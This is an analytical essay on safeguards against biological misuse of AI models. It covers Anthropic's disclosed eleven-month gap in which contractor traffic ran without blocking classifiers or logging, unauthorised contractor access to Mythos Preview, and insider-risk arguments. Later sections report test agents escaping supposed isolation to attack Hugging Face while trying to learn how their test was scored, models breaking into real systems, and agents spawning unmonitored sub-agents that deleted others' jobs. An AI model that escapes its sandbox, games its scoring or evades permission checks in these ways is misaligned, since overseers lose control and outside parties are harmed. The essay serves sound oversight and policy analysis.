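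Specialists can't stand in for novices, however. Someone with decades of experience can't forget it to find out what a beginner would misunderstand, so an uplift trial needs many actual beginners. OpenAI's 2024 study had 25 people in each arm and could detect only very large effects. Detecting an effect half as big takes about four times as many people. But OpenAI deliberately kept the numbers down because every repetition of the trial exposes a new group to information about biological threats. Uplift trials are the hardest of these purposes to serve safely because they need the most people, and those people must be inexperienced. Harmless tasks are also a poorer substitute for dangerous ones when the trial is on paper.

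The case for removing the filters is weakest for general feedback work, in which developers pay contractors to talk to a model and rate its replies. Developers use the ratings to make the model more helpful. A block during this work loses the developer one rating, whereas a block during a capability test can change the result. Most feedback conversations also have nothing to do with biology. The Next Web reports that at Anthropic, about 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges in this kind of work with the blocking classifiers off. If live classifiers had refused 0.05% of those exchanges, the rate for Anthropic's newest system on ordinary conversations, they would have interrupted about 66,500. The real figure might have been higher, because some contractors were deliberately probing for harmful replies.

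There are two reasonable arguments for exempting feedback work anyway. First, a blocked answer gets no rating, so the model would receive less feedback on legitimate biology that is close to what the classifiers block. A small group of vetted biologists could supply that feedback. Second, contractors may rate versions of a model that are still in training, and a linear probe works only with the activations it learned from, so each new version might need a new probe. But an exchange classifier reads text, so it can work with any version, although it needs more computing power. Neither argument justifies exempting everyone on the platform, and neither seems to have been Anthropic's reason, since the classifiers were off because of a setting meant for internal use.

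### What outside testers get, and why they want more

Government institutes now test many of the strongest models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 system card, from February 2026, has separate sections on a virology uplift trial, red-teaming by experts, and red-teaming with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, from April, lists CAISI as an external evaluator of biological and cyber capabilities, and the UK AI Security Institute as an evaluator of cyber capabilities.

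"External evaluation" can involve very different kinds of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three levels in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals or the classifiers' verdicts, and white-box access is full access to both. Anthropic gave the British and American institutes more than black-box access by letting them see its classifiers' scores.

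Charnock and colleagues count helpful-only models and the ability to disable classifiers as black-box access, because testers still see only text. A developer can therefore fix the refusal problem without revealing much about how its model works, so trade secrets are a weak reason for withholding a helpful-only model. The risk of misuse is a better reason, and they acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with an attack.

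They argue for wider access because restricted tests produce false reassurance. An evaluator who can use only the public product may hit refusals, blocks and query limits, then report finding no dangerous capability. A government or customer may take that as independent confirmation that the model is safe. The paper also warns that when developers publish only results obtained with safeguards on, a system looks less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak.

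The reasoning is sound, as the invented test above illustrates, but the paper doesn't measure how often restricted access has led evaluators to miss something. A test of the public product is good evidence about that product and misleads only when someone treats it as evidence about the underlying model. The argument also doesn't support giving many people access, since a few evaluators with a helpful-only model would meet most of the need.

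Good outside testers are worth that access. The UK institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report. Yet outside testers often get very little time. The UK institute and the evaluation company Apollo had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A drawback of the longer period is that the released model may differ greatly from the one the evaluators tested.

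A helpful-only model makes a short test more productive because evaluators don't have to spend their week on jailbreaks. OpenAI's students, for example, spent part of their five hours on them. Evaluators still need time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, and Charnock and colleagues think this usually takes more than three weeks.

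## Recorded cases in which the filters were off

About 50,000 Anthropic contractors used the company's models over eleven months with the biological classifiers off, apparently because the company had misconfigured its software. Anthropic disclosed this on 14 August 2026 in its second Risk Report, a periodic assessment of whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. The Next Web covered the episode in detail.

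### How one setting turned off two safeguards

Anthropic first released models with these classifiers in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers blocked nothing on the company's human feedback platforms. This happened because the contractors' traffic carried a flag, a marker that determines how the software treats traffic. Anthropic had meant this flag for internal use only.

The flag turned off alert logging as well as blocking. Anthropic writes that flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", so nobody could later find a suspicious exchange without searching the raw transcripts.

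The gap probably lasted so long partly because, with blocking and logging both off, the platforms looked the same as if no contractor had ever asked a dangerous question. If logging had been on, the contractors' roughly 133 million exchanges would have sent reviewers about 200 alerts a day, at the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05%. Someone would probably have asked why so many alerts came from conversations that the system had let through.

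The 133 million exchanges come to about 2,660 per person on average. The vast majority of contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Turning off the classifiers would have added little risk if they could only choose between two prepared answers, because they couldn't have asked the model for anything.

### How vendors screened the contractors

Anthropic left the vetting of contractors to the outside vendors that hired them. It now writes that many of these vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 threat actors are people with only basic technical training, and they are the people the classifiers were mainly supposed to stop.

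Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the company's protections. Customers who wanted an exemption had to pass this vetting, but at the time tens of thousands of contractors effectively had the same exemption without it.

In a footnote to the August report, Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. A job as a red-teamer would have been enough to get access without the classifiers. The footnote doesn't establish that anyone did this. Outsiders had no obvious way to know that the classifiers were off, so few people could have sought the work for that reason. But a red-teamer could have found out quickly, because the job involved asking harmful questions.

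During the same months, Anthropic was offering hackers a bounty for jailbreaks that beat its classifiers. Because of the gap, the blogger thezvi says that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had avoided them altogether, without needing a jailbreak.

### Which models the contractors used

Public accounts don't make clear which models the contractors had. Clubic (2026), a French technology site, reports that they were rating Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Those can't have been the only models, because Fable 5 came out in June 2026, two months after the gap closed. Contractors may have rated early versions during training, but the traffic goes back to May 2025.

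The February report names Claude Opus 4.6 as the most capable model with Anthropic's stricter protections, which include the blocking classifiers. Anthropic introduced those protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If contractors were using released models, the ones that should have had classifiers were probably in the range from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6.

The Next Web's account doesn't break down the 133 million exchanges by model. Some may have involved weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, which had lighter protections even for the public. If so, the figure overstates how much protection the contractors' traffic lost.

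It is also uncertain whether the models still had their refusal training. Most contractors were probably rating versions of the assistant that Anthropic meant to release, which would normally have had at least some refusal training. Red-teamers could have received a less restricted version. The February report has a section on a version of Opus 4.6 "with reduced refusals", so such a model existed during the gap, but nothing in the published accounts shows that it was used on the feedback platforms.

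The answer greatly affects the risk, because a helpful-only model might have answered a plain request for help with a weapon. Classifier-exempt access is the more likely description for most of the 50,000, but this is a guess.

### What the search of old conversations found

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent during the eleven months, instructing it to flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

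| Source of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff, according to The Next Web |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | No reading mentioned |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| All other traffic | 62 | All 62 |

Staff read 92 transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though they identified a handful of conversations as potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

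Searching all the traffic was much better than sampling it, because malicious users are so rare that even a million sampled exchanges could easily have contained none. But the result depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 would have recognised, and neither The Next Web nor Clubic reports a test of that.

If the search catches a share $r$ of the concerning transcripts, and there are $N$ of them, the chance that it flags none is

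$$P(\text{none flagged}) = (1-r)^N$$

If there were five concerning transcripts, a search that caught 90% of such cases would miss all five about one time in 100,000, and a search that caught 30% would miss all five about 17% of the time. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the chance of missing one transcript is independent of missing the others. One careful person would probably disguise all five conversations in the same way, so a search that missed one would be likely to miss the rest.

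The search could have missed a careful person. Sonnet 5 read what the people wrote but apparently not the model's replies, and Anthropic had adopted exchange classifiers because reading only one side misses some attacks. A person who presented weapons work as ordinary research would have been even harder to spot. LatchBio's tests of agents and classifiers on disguised biology tasks suggest that such disguises often work.

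Sonnet 5 also flagged very few transcripts. Live classifiers would have blocked an estimated 66,500 exchanges, more than 50 times the number of transcripts that Sonnet 5 marked as high risk. The comparison is rough, since one transcript can contain many exchanges, but it suggests that the search used a strict standard. A strict standard gives staff a manageable number of transcripts to read but misses more borderline ones.

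The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of the review. Anthropic had good reason to expect harmful questions in them, because red-teamers were assigned to ask such questions. But it also identified red-teaming as the job through which a malicious person could have got in, and the assignment would have given that person cover. Staff read only 30 of these 378 transcripts. If 34 of the 378 had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in twenty. Even reading every transcript might not have shown whether anyone was malicious, since a sincere red-teamer and a malicious one can type the same question.

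(Clubic describes the red-teaming as the work of internal teams, which would make it less worrying. That is hard to reconcile with the numbers, because Anthropic had already counted its own teams' 757 transcripts separately.)

Anthropic's point about short conversations is reassuring only if attackers need help over a long period. thezvi doubts that they do, because one answer may be enough. Probably few of the 50,000 had both the skill and the intention to exploit a single answer, but the vendors weren't screening for either.

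The review is therefore good evidence that no contractor openly used Claude for a long weapons project. It is much weaker evidence that no one asked a few well-disguised questions, or did so as part of a red-teaming job.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

The August report also describes a case in which contractors knowingly broke the rules. In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company that contractors had access they shouldn't have had. Anthropic confirmed that a few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw and used models outside their assigned work.

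One of those models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April and withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic had also judged it likely to have crossed CB-1. The unauthorised access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for roughly two of them, during which the model ran without classifiers to block biological misuse.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took the model's weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks. The contractors could use the model for two weeks, nearly all of that time before the tip, and the published accounts don't mention any earlier internal alarm.

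Anthropic checked the conversation logs and considered the risk low. thezvi agrees that the contractors probably weren't working on biological weapons. He would worry far more about distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a competing model. That model could acquire some of the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

This may be the case that The Next Web (2026) reported in April, when Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems. The dates and the model match, but the descriptions differ slightly. In the April report, someone employed at a contractor appeared to have helped a group get in, whereas in August Anthropic described only a few contractors. If both accounts concern one incident, some of the people who used the model may not have been contractors, and even a perfect check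 on the vendors' employees would not have covered them.

The two failures occurred on the same platforms and ended in the same month, so investigating one may have led to the discovery of the other. Anthropic has said it found the eleven-month gap after its February report, but the news accounts don't explain how.

### How Anthropic changed its risk rating

In February, while the gap was open, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would contribute to known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The company now writes that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has retroactively raised the rating for that period to low.

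The August rating for chemical and biological weapons is "low but not negligible", even though the gap had closed four months earlier. The Next Web reports that finding the gap made Anthropic think it more likely that it has other undiscovered gaps of this kind, which helps to explain the rating. The company's models had also become more capable since February, which would raise the risk from any remaining gap.

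Much of the press coverage focused on a different rating, the one for misalignment risk, which also rose from very low to low. This is the risk that a model causes catastrophic harm by pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic raised the rating mainly because of incidents in hacking tests. The Next Web considers the biological gap the more serious disclosure.

Anthropic's labels have no strict numerical definitions, so it is difficult to tell how much risk either change represents. The closest thing to a number is its estimate for novel weapons, which thezvi summarises. For each potential attacker, Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance of an attempt and a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds. If an attempt succeeds, it estimates a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone releases the weapon, deliberately or by accident.

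Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000 per attacker, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which corresponds to about ten potential attackers. thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, particularly the chance of an accidental release. Even on Anthropic's figures, the top of the range is 400 times the bottom, so a one-step change in a verbal rating conveys very little about the size of the risk.

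No outside body has reviewed the August rating at the company's request. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with some oversight of the company, can now demand an external review of the Risk Reports but had not asked for one. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 check part of the report, with access to internal documents and messages, but according to Clubic that check covered the section on misalignment and not the one on biological weapons.

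### Other safeguards that were off without anyone noticing

Anthropic suspects that it has similar problems elsewhere, and the same report supports this by describing several, which thezvi discusses at length. In one case, an employee whose use of AI was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, and old instructions caused those to run without permission checks or monitoring. Staff noticed only because an agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

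In another case, Anthropic set up filters to keep certain research transcripts out of its training data, but they were misconfigured and removed nothing for several generations of models. The company discovered this while looking into a recent model's odd behaviour.

Both cases resemble the contractor gap, although neither involved biology. In each, a safeguard existed, everyone assumed it was working, and the failure itself produced no signal. Anthropic learned of these failures from their side effects, just as it learned of the Mythos Preview access from an outsider. Failures that have no side effects and that no outsider reports would be the hardest to find.

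thezvi's overall verdict is fairly generous. He would have expected mistakes at least this bad and is glad that Anthropic published them, provided it isn't leaving out the worst. What bothers him is how long the mistakes last and how many people or conversations they affect before anyone notices.

Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. By mid-August, according to The Next Web, no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Competitors may have found no such gaps, but they may also not have looked, or not have disclosed what they found.

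### Harm without a malicious employee

OpenAI's most serious disclosure of the summer concerned hacking. Developers reduce a model's safeguards when testing its hacking ability, for the same reason they do in biology tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was running such a test on about 1,200 AI agents it believed were isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models.

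Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the research organisation METR, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and exchanged messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. Their main aim seems to have been to work out how the test was scored. No employee had asked them to attack anyone. thezvi therefore describes most of the harm as incidental.

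The incident prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests, and it found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. US Representative Casar's office (2026) then wrote to ask the company, among other things, what the 141,006 test runs in its review had covered and whether it could confirm that there had been only three incidents. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth.

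The incidents Anthropic had reported by late August happened in outside partners' systems. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its strongest models as agents.

These cases are only partly relevant to biology. An agent can break into a computer system without human help, but for a biological weapon, someone still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work. A model with its classifiers off is therefore much less likely to cause biological harm without a person who intends it. The hacking cases are more informative about supervision. OpenAI mistakenly believed that its agents were isolated, and Anthropic mistakenly believed that its classifiers covered its contractors. In OpenAI's case, the victim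 noticed the attack within days, but if a contractor had copied down a useful answer about a pathogen, there would have been no victim to report it.

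## Is access to unfiltered models a security risk?

Nobody has shown that the contractor gap or the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview helped anyone build a weapon. The case for treating unfiltered access as a security problem therefore rests mainly on an argument about insiders, meaning employees, contractors, outside testers and anyone else with authorised access:

1. Developers run blocking classifiers because their strongest models may give serious uplift to someone who wants a biological weapon.
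2. An insider who can use a model without the classifiers can get that uplift.
3. Some insiders may be malicious, and others may be coerced or have their accounts stolen.
4. Developers should therefore protect this access as they would protect other dangerous assets.

Developers can hardly reject the opening premise, since it is their reason for blocking the public. The premise is better supported for well-resourced attackers than for novices. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could help well-resourced attackers significantly without its safeguards, while the laboratory trial found a modest and uncertain benefit for novices.

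The next step in the argument holds most clearly for a helpful-only model, which isn't trained to refuse. An insider with classifier-exempt access still has to get past refusal training, but developers added the classifiers because they didn't trust that training to be enough on its own.

The third step doesn't require an insider who wants to hurt anyone. Anthropic's 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections lists phishing and the coercion of employees among the ways an attacker might reach the model's weights. Both would work at least as well for an attacker who only wanted to use the model. The Next Web reports that the contractors in the Mythos Preview incident exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. Such a key often works for anyone who has a copy, so a developer who knows whose key it is may still not know who is using it.

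*Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, an article in the news publication Transformer, also describes malicious insiders with unrestricted models as one of the biggest worries about internal use. It adds that AI companies' security is poor enough for outsiders to get in as well.

Anthropic is not the only company that runs models without safeguards. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a briefing in which Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI said that AI companies often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards off. But their examples were about hacking, and Chan did not tie his claim about missing safeguards to a specific case. The briefing is some evidence that the practice is common, but it doesn't show how many people can use a model with its biological classifiers off.

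If the premises hold, access to unfiltered models needs some protection. How much depends on how much uplift the models provide and how many people have access, neither of which can be determined from the argument alone.

### Misusing a model and stealing it

Anthropic divided its ASL-3 protections into deployment measures, which target misuse, and security controls, which aim to prevent theft of the weights. An insider with unfiltered access could misuse the model without being stopped by either, because the classifiers don't apply to them and they don't need to steal the weights.

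Stealing a model is difficult because the thief has to copy a very large file without being caught and then find the hardware to run it. A thief who succeeds has the model permanently and without classifiers, and can train away its refusals. The developer can't see what the thief asks or withdraw the model.

An insider can misuse a model just by asking it a question and reading the answer, which is much easier than stealing the model. But each case of misuse is probably less harmful than a theft, because the developer can end the insider's access at any time and, if it kept the conversations, can find out what the insider learned.

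Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computing environments where it keeps model weights. This helps protect the weights from theft, but does little to stop an insider from taking an unfiltered model's answers. If the weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and the limit were 10 gigabytes a day, copying them out would take 100 days, which would give the security team plenty of time to notice. A thousand-word answer takes up only a few kilobytes, and an insider could read it on a screen and write it down by hand.

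Misuse also leaves fewer traces. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, describes a July incident in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions during hacking tests at the UK AI Security Institute. Staff noticed unusual internet traffic leaving the institute's network and contained the problem within about an hour. An insider who asks a model about a pathogen creates no unusual traffic, and if the insider is a red-teamer, the question looks normal too.

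An insider's affiliation can also mislead reviewers. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026) reports that Anthropic was suspicious of the grant application for virus research partly because of its link to a military institute. The same question looks more innocent coming from an insider, whose affiliation is with the AI company or one of its partners.

Transformer suggests that a malicious insider could use a model to send its own weights to a foreign government. A version without hacking safeguards would be the obvious choice, so weak control over who can use a model also makes its weights easier to steal.

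### How the number of people changes the risk

Suppose that each person with access has the same small probability $p$ of trying to misuse it, and that each person's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. The chance that none of $N$ people tries is $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that at least one does is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is 1 in 100,000, a figure invented for illustration, the chance is about 0.05% for 50 people and about 39% for 50,000.

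| Chance that any one person tries | 50 people | 500 people | 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 99.3% |

Nobody knows the value of $p$, and the last column shows how much the risk depends on it. The comparison between columns is more reliable than any single entry. As long as the risk is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of people with access. A developer that cuts access from 50,000 people to 50 therefore cuts the risk roughly a thousandfold, even if it learns nothing about them.

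The chance of an attack is lower than 39%, because a person who tries to misuse the model still has to get useful answers, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and avoid arrest. If one attempt in 200 ended in a working weapon, the chance would be about 0.2%. Few companies would knowingly accept even that chance of contributing to a catastrophe in order to collect ratings of chatbot answers.

The formula's weakest assumption is that everyone has the same $p$, as if the developer had picked its testers at random from the population. But people apply for these jobs, and someone who wants unfiltered access has an extra reason to apply.

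If a company chooses 50 testers at random from 500 applicants, exactly one of whom wants help with a weapon, it has a 10% chance of hiring that person. That is 200 times the 0.05% calculated with the formula for 50 people. Vetting that catches nine out of ten malicious applicants would lower the chance to 1%, which is still 20 times the 0.05%.

Even these figures may be too low. A malicious applicant with a background in biology, or a talent for jailbreaks, might look like an excellent candidate. They could also apply to other vendors after a rejection. With a 10% chance of approval at each of five vendors, they would have a 41% chance of being approved by at least one.

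Keeping the group with access small is a good defence against people who turn malicious after they are hired or who come across the access by accident. It is a weaker defence against people who seek the access out, for whom the quality of the vetting matters more. Press coverage in August 2026 made it public that jobs with this access have existed, which makes deliberate applications more likely.

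### The anthrax letters

In the best-known suspected insider attack in biology, the suspect belonged to a much smaller group than Anthropic's contractors. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent the anthrax letters and acted alone. Ivins was a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious-disease research institute in Maryland, where he had worked on anthrax vaccines for about two decades. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. The Justice Department closed the investigation in 2010.

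Part of the evidence was a genetic match between the spores in the letters and a flask that Ivins kept. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the laboratory science and reported in 2011 that the match was consistent with the flask being the source, but that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee didn't assess the FBI's other evidence or take a position on whether Ivins was guilty.

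If the FBI was right, the case supports the argument's third step. The man it identified as the attacker was an experienced government scientist whose job was to protect people from the disease, and his employer had trusted him with it for years. More than 100 people had access to material from the flask, so investigators could not simply look up who had held it.

A separate panel, mostly psychiatrists, later reviewed Ivins's medical records with a court's permission and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. That finding concerns how the institute vetted its staff, and it would be just as troubling if he had nothing to do with the letters.

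The 2001 anthrax case is a weaker guide to how likely an AI insider is to attack. One incident is not enough to estimate that probability, especially when the culprit's identity is still in dispute. Ivins also had spores, equipment and decades of practice, whereas a contractor with an unfiltered model has only its text. The nearest equivalent in AI would be someone who already has laboratory skills and takes a job testing models to get the information they lack.

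US law treats laboratory staff as a potential security risk. A 2002 law requires people to pass a government background check before they work with listed pathogens and toxins. Later rules require laboratories that hold the most dangerous of these to keep assessing their staff after hiring. The phrase "like other dangerous assets" therefore has a fairly concrete meaning in biology, although AI models don't necessarily need the same controls as anthrax.

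### Objections

The most natural objection to treating this access as a security risk is that testers are few and known. A developer has each tester's name, address and contract, and may log every question they ask. Almost anyone can open an account on the public product, even under a false name. If the public product's classifiers let even a few attackers through, those attackers could easily outnumber any malicious testers.

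The risk from access to unfiltered models is small if few people have it. Suppose the classifiers stop 99% of malicious users, and that people with unfiltered access are as likely to be malicious as the public. Each person with unfiltered access then adds as much risk as 100 ordinary users. Fifty testers add as much risk as 5,000 more ordinary users, which hardly matters to a company with millions of customers, but 50,000 contractors add as much as 5 million. This calculation leaves out people who take the job to get access, so it probably understates the risk from both groups.

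Users can also be known without being well screened or monitored. Anthropic's contractors were known to the vendors that hired them, but many of those vendors screened them poorly. Outside evaluators are usually much better known, but according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a summary of its safety practices, their tests use settings that prevent the content from being stored, when eligible. This is probably reasonable, since evaluators may not want a developer to keep their test questions. But Anthropic would then know who had access and have no record of what they asked.

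Another objection is that text alone is not a weapon, because an attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and manual skill. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with language models completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than those without. Unlike a pathogen, an unfiltered answer also can't leak from a building and infect a city.

These points are true, and they are good reasons not to require the security of a high-containment laboratory. But they count equally against running classifiers on the public product. If text gives so little uplift that insider access doesn't matter, the developer is blocking thousands of biologists for no benefit. A company that thinks the classifiers justify blocking those biologists can't consistently treat the same answers as harmless when a contractor reads them. The objection is also weaker for expert teams, which may already have the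 laboratory and lack only the knowledge.

Some critics would argue that a malicious person doesn't need a job at a vendor if they can download an open-weight model, train away its refusals and run it at home, where nobody else sees the questions. Anthropic's 2025 standard supports part of this argument. It says in a footnote that safeguards are probably so easy to remove by further training that a model with released weights might never pass the required red-teaming.

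How much an insider gains therefore depends on how much better the developer's best model is at biology than the best one anyone can download. If an open model were equally good, unfiltered access to the closed model would add almost nothing, and neither would the closed model's classifiers. This is therefore another objection to using classifiers at all, rather than to controls on insiders. Access to the closed model is worth protecting while it remains better. That access becomes less valuable as open models improve, so there is reason to review the controls regularly and relax them for models that no longer have an advantage.

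Safety researchers complain that restrictions slow down their work. Outside testers sometimes get a week or less with a model before its release. If background checks took two weeks, the developer might release the model before anyone had tested it properly, which could make the public less safe. Uplift trials are especially vulnerable to such delays because they need many inexperienced participants.

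Restricting access would burden the people who measure dangerous capabilities, and a rule that made their work impossible would defeat its own purpose. But this objection applies to only a small part of the access that developers have given. Turning the classifiers on for the Anthropic contractors who rated ordinary conversations would not have delayed any safety tests. A restriction based on what each task requires would affect a few hundred testers at most, and a developer could vet many of them before a model was ready.

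The last objection is that a security team has limited time and should perhaps spend nearly all of it protecting the weights. Weight theft is worse than insider misuse because the thief gets everything an insider gets, permanently and without supervision, and can pass it on to others.

The comparison also depends on how likely each incident is. Suppose a theft would do 100 times as much harm as one insider's misuse but was 1,000 times less likely. Misuse would then account for ten times as much expected harm. These figures are invented, but a large difference in likelihood is plausible, because Anthropic had more than 100 controls against theft in 2025, while tens of thousands of people could misuse a model by typing prompts. Additional effort may well reduce the most risk when applied to the neglected problem, even if that problem is smaller overall.

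Together, the objections justify keeping controls light for small groups of established testers, but they do little to justify open-ended access for large numbers of contractors. Only the open-weight objection could remove the need for controls entirely, because it would also remove the need for the classifiers.

### Which rules count this risk

Developers' frameworks and the new AI laws cover theft much more extensively than misuse by insiders. The main ones are Anthropic's ASL-3 standards and its current Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act.

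| Rules | Theft of the weights | Misuse by someone with unfiltered access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standards (2025) | Covered, with exclusions for some insiders and for states | Partly covered, through a condition on "trusted users" |
| Anthropic's current policy | Covered | At most through a recommendation to the whole industry about malicious insiders |
| OpenAI's framework (2025 version) | Covered | Not clearly covered for staff and contractors |
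| Google DeepMind's framework (2025 version) | Covered | Not clearly covered for staff and contractors |
| EU code of practice | Covered, including theft by insiders | Not named, but general duties could cover it |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Covered | Covered as part of "internal use", with no minimum standard |

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard applies only to theft. It covers "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones, and it distinguishes them by access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process the weights. A sophisticated insider has standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. The standard also excludes insiders whom a state has compromised.

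Anthropic justifies leaving out the most capable outside attackers, such as states that target it specifically, by arguing that the model shouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This makes sense for a government with its own weapons scientists, but not for an engineer who can request access to the weights and knows no biology. Such an engineer is also out of scope, meaning Anthropic didn't claim its protections would be enough to stop them, although anyone who wants access to the weights needs a second person's approval. When it introduced the standards, the company said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

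A contractor who chats with a model would usually be a basic insider, if the standard counts contractors at all. But the standard would apply only if they tried to steal the weights, so it wouldn't cover a contractor who asked the model for help with a weapon.

The companion standard on deployment is more relevant. Before Anthropic gives "trusted users" access to a model with reduced safeguards, it has to set criteria for doing so and show that other controls give equivalent assurance. The standard suggests combining vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and incident response plans. It recognizes the risk more clearly than anything else in the company frameworks.

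Anthropic's report on how it met that condition describes exemptions for verified customers but doesn't mention the contractors, who started working without the classifiers in the same month. Their access could hardly have met the condition, since there were no classifier logs and little vetting. Anthropic had a rule for this kind of risk in 2025 but didn't apply it to the largest group with access.

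Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It addresses malicious insiders in a recommendation to the industry, which is weaker than a promise by Anthropic. The recommendation's practical effect depends on who counts as malicious. It covers misuse if the term includes a red-teamer who uses the job to get help with weapons, but a developer could also read it as a warning about engineers who copy weights.

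OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards against biological misuse before the company deploys a model externally. Once a model reaches the High level, separate security controls apply, mainly to protect the model from theft and tampering. The framework also allows a developer to rely on trust in particular users as a safeguard. That could justify giving vetted scientists more access, but the framework doesn't specify how the same reasoning applies to employees or contractors who use a model before its release.

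The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework makes a similar division between security measures, which protect the weights, and deployment measures, which limit misuse. For a model that could seriously help with biological weapons, it recommends roughly the second of five security levels devised by RAND, a research organisation. RAND's second level is for professional but opportunistic attackers, and insiders first appear as a named threat at the third. Anthropic's standard was stricter on this point because it included at least some insiders. The DeepMind framework also addresses large-scale internal use, but mainly because models might speed up AI research or escape control.

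The EU code goes further on insider theft. Its signatories, which include all three companies, agree to protect models against unauthorised access as well as theft, and to background checks for employees and contractors who could obtain the weights. The contractors' use of Mythos Preview through an API key would count as unauthorised access. A red-teamer who asks for weapons help during assigned work has authorised access, so the security provisions don't clearly apply. The code's broader duty to manage severe risks throughout a model's life could still cover that person, if a developer or regulator read it that way.

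The code also increases unfiltered access, because it calls for developers to give independent evaluators the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. The earlier comparison of test scores showed good reasons for this, but regulators are encouraging the access without having spelled out how to protect it. Wright reports that on 24 August 2026 the EU's AI Office used new powers to formally request details of leading AI companies' security practices. The answers could show whether the companies consider what insiders ask the models to be part of security.

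The American state laws are the broadest as written. SB 53, the only one in force, requires developers to explain how they assess and manage any catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, as Transformer reports. The law counts expert-level help with a biological weapon as a source of catastrophic risk, so misuse by an employee fits naturally under that requirement. It also requires the largest developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights against theft by insiders and outsiders. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has nearly identical wording on internal use.

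Neither law sets a minimum standard for developers. Under SB 53, the largest developers send California's emergency office a summary of their internal risks about every three months. The public can't read these summaries, and Transformer reports that a single adviser is assigned to review them. New York's financial regulator will be able to issue more detailed rules, so the RAISE Act could become stricter in practice.

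Companies may also see the risk of internal use mainly as the model itself misbehaving. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, for example, puts its detailed description of internal monitoring in an appendix to the section on misalignment. Monitoring built to catch a misbehaving model may also catch a person asking about pathogens, but a developer would need to design and test it for both.

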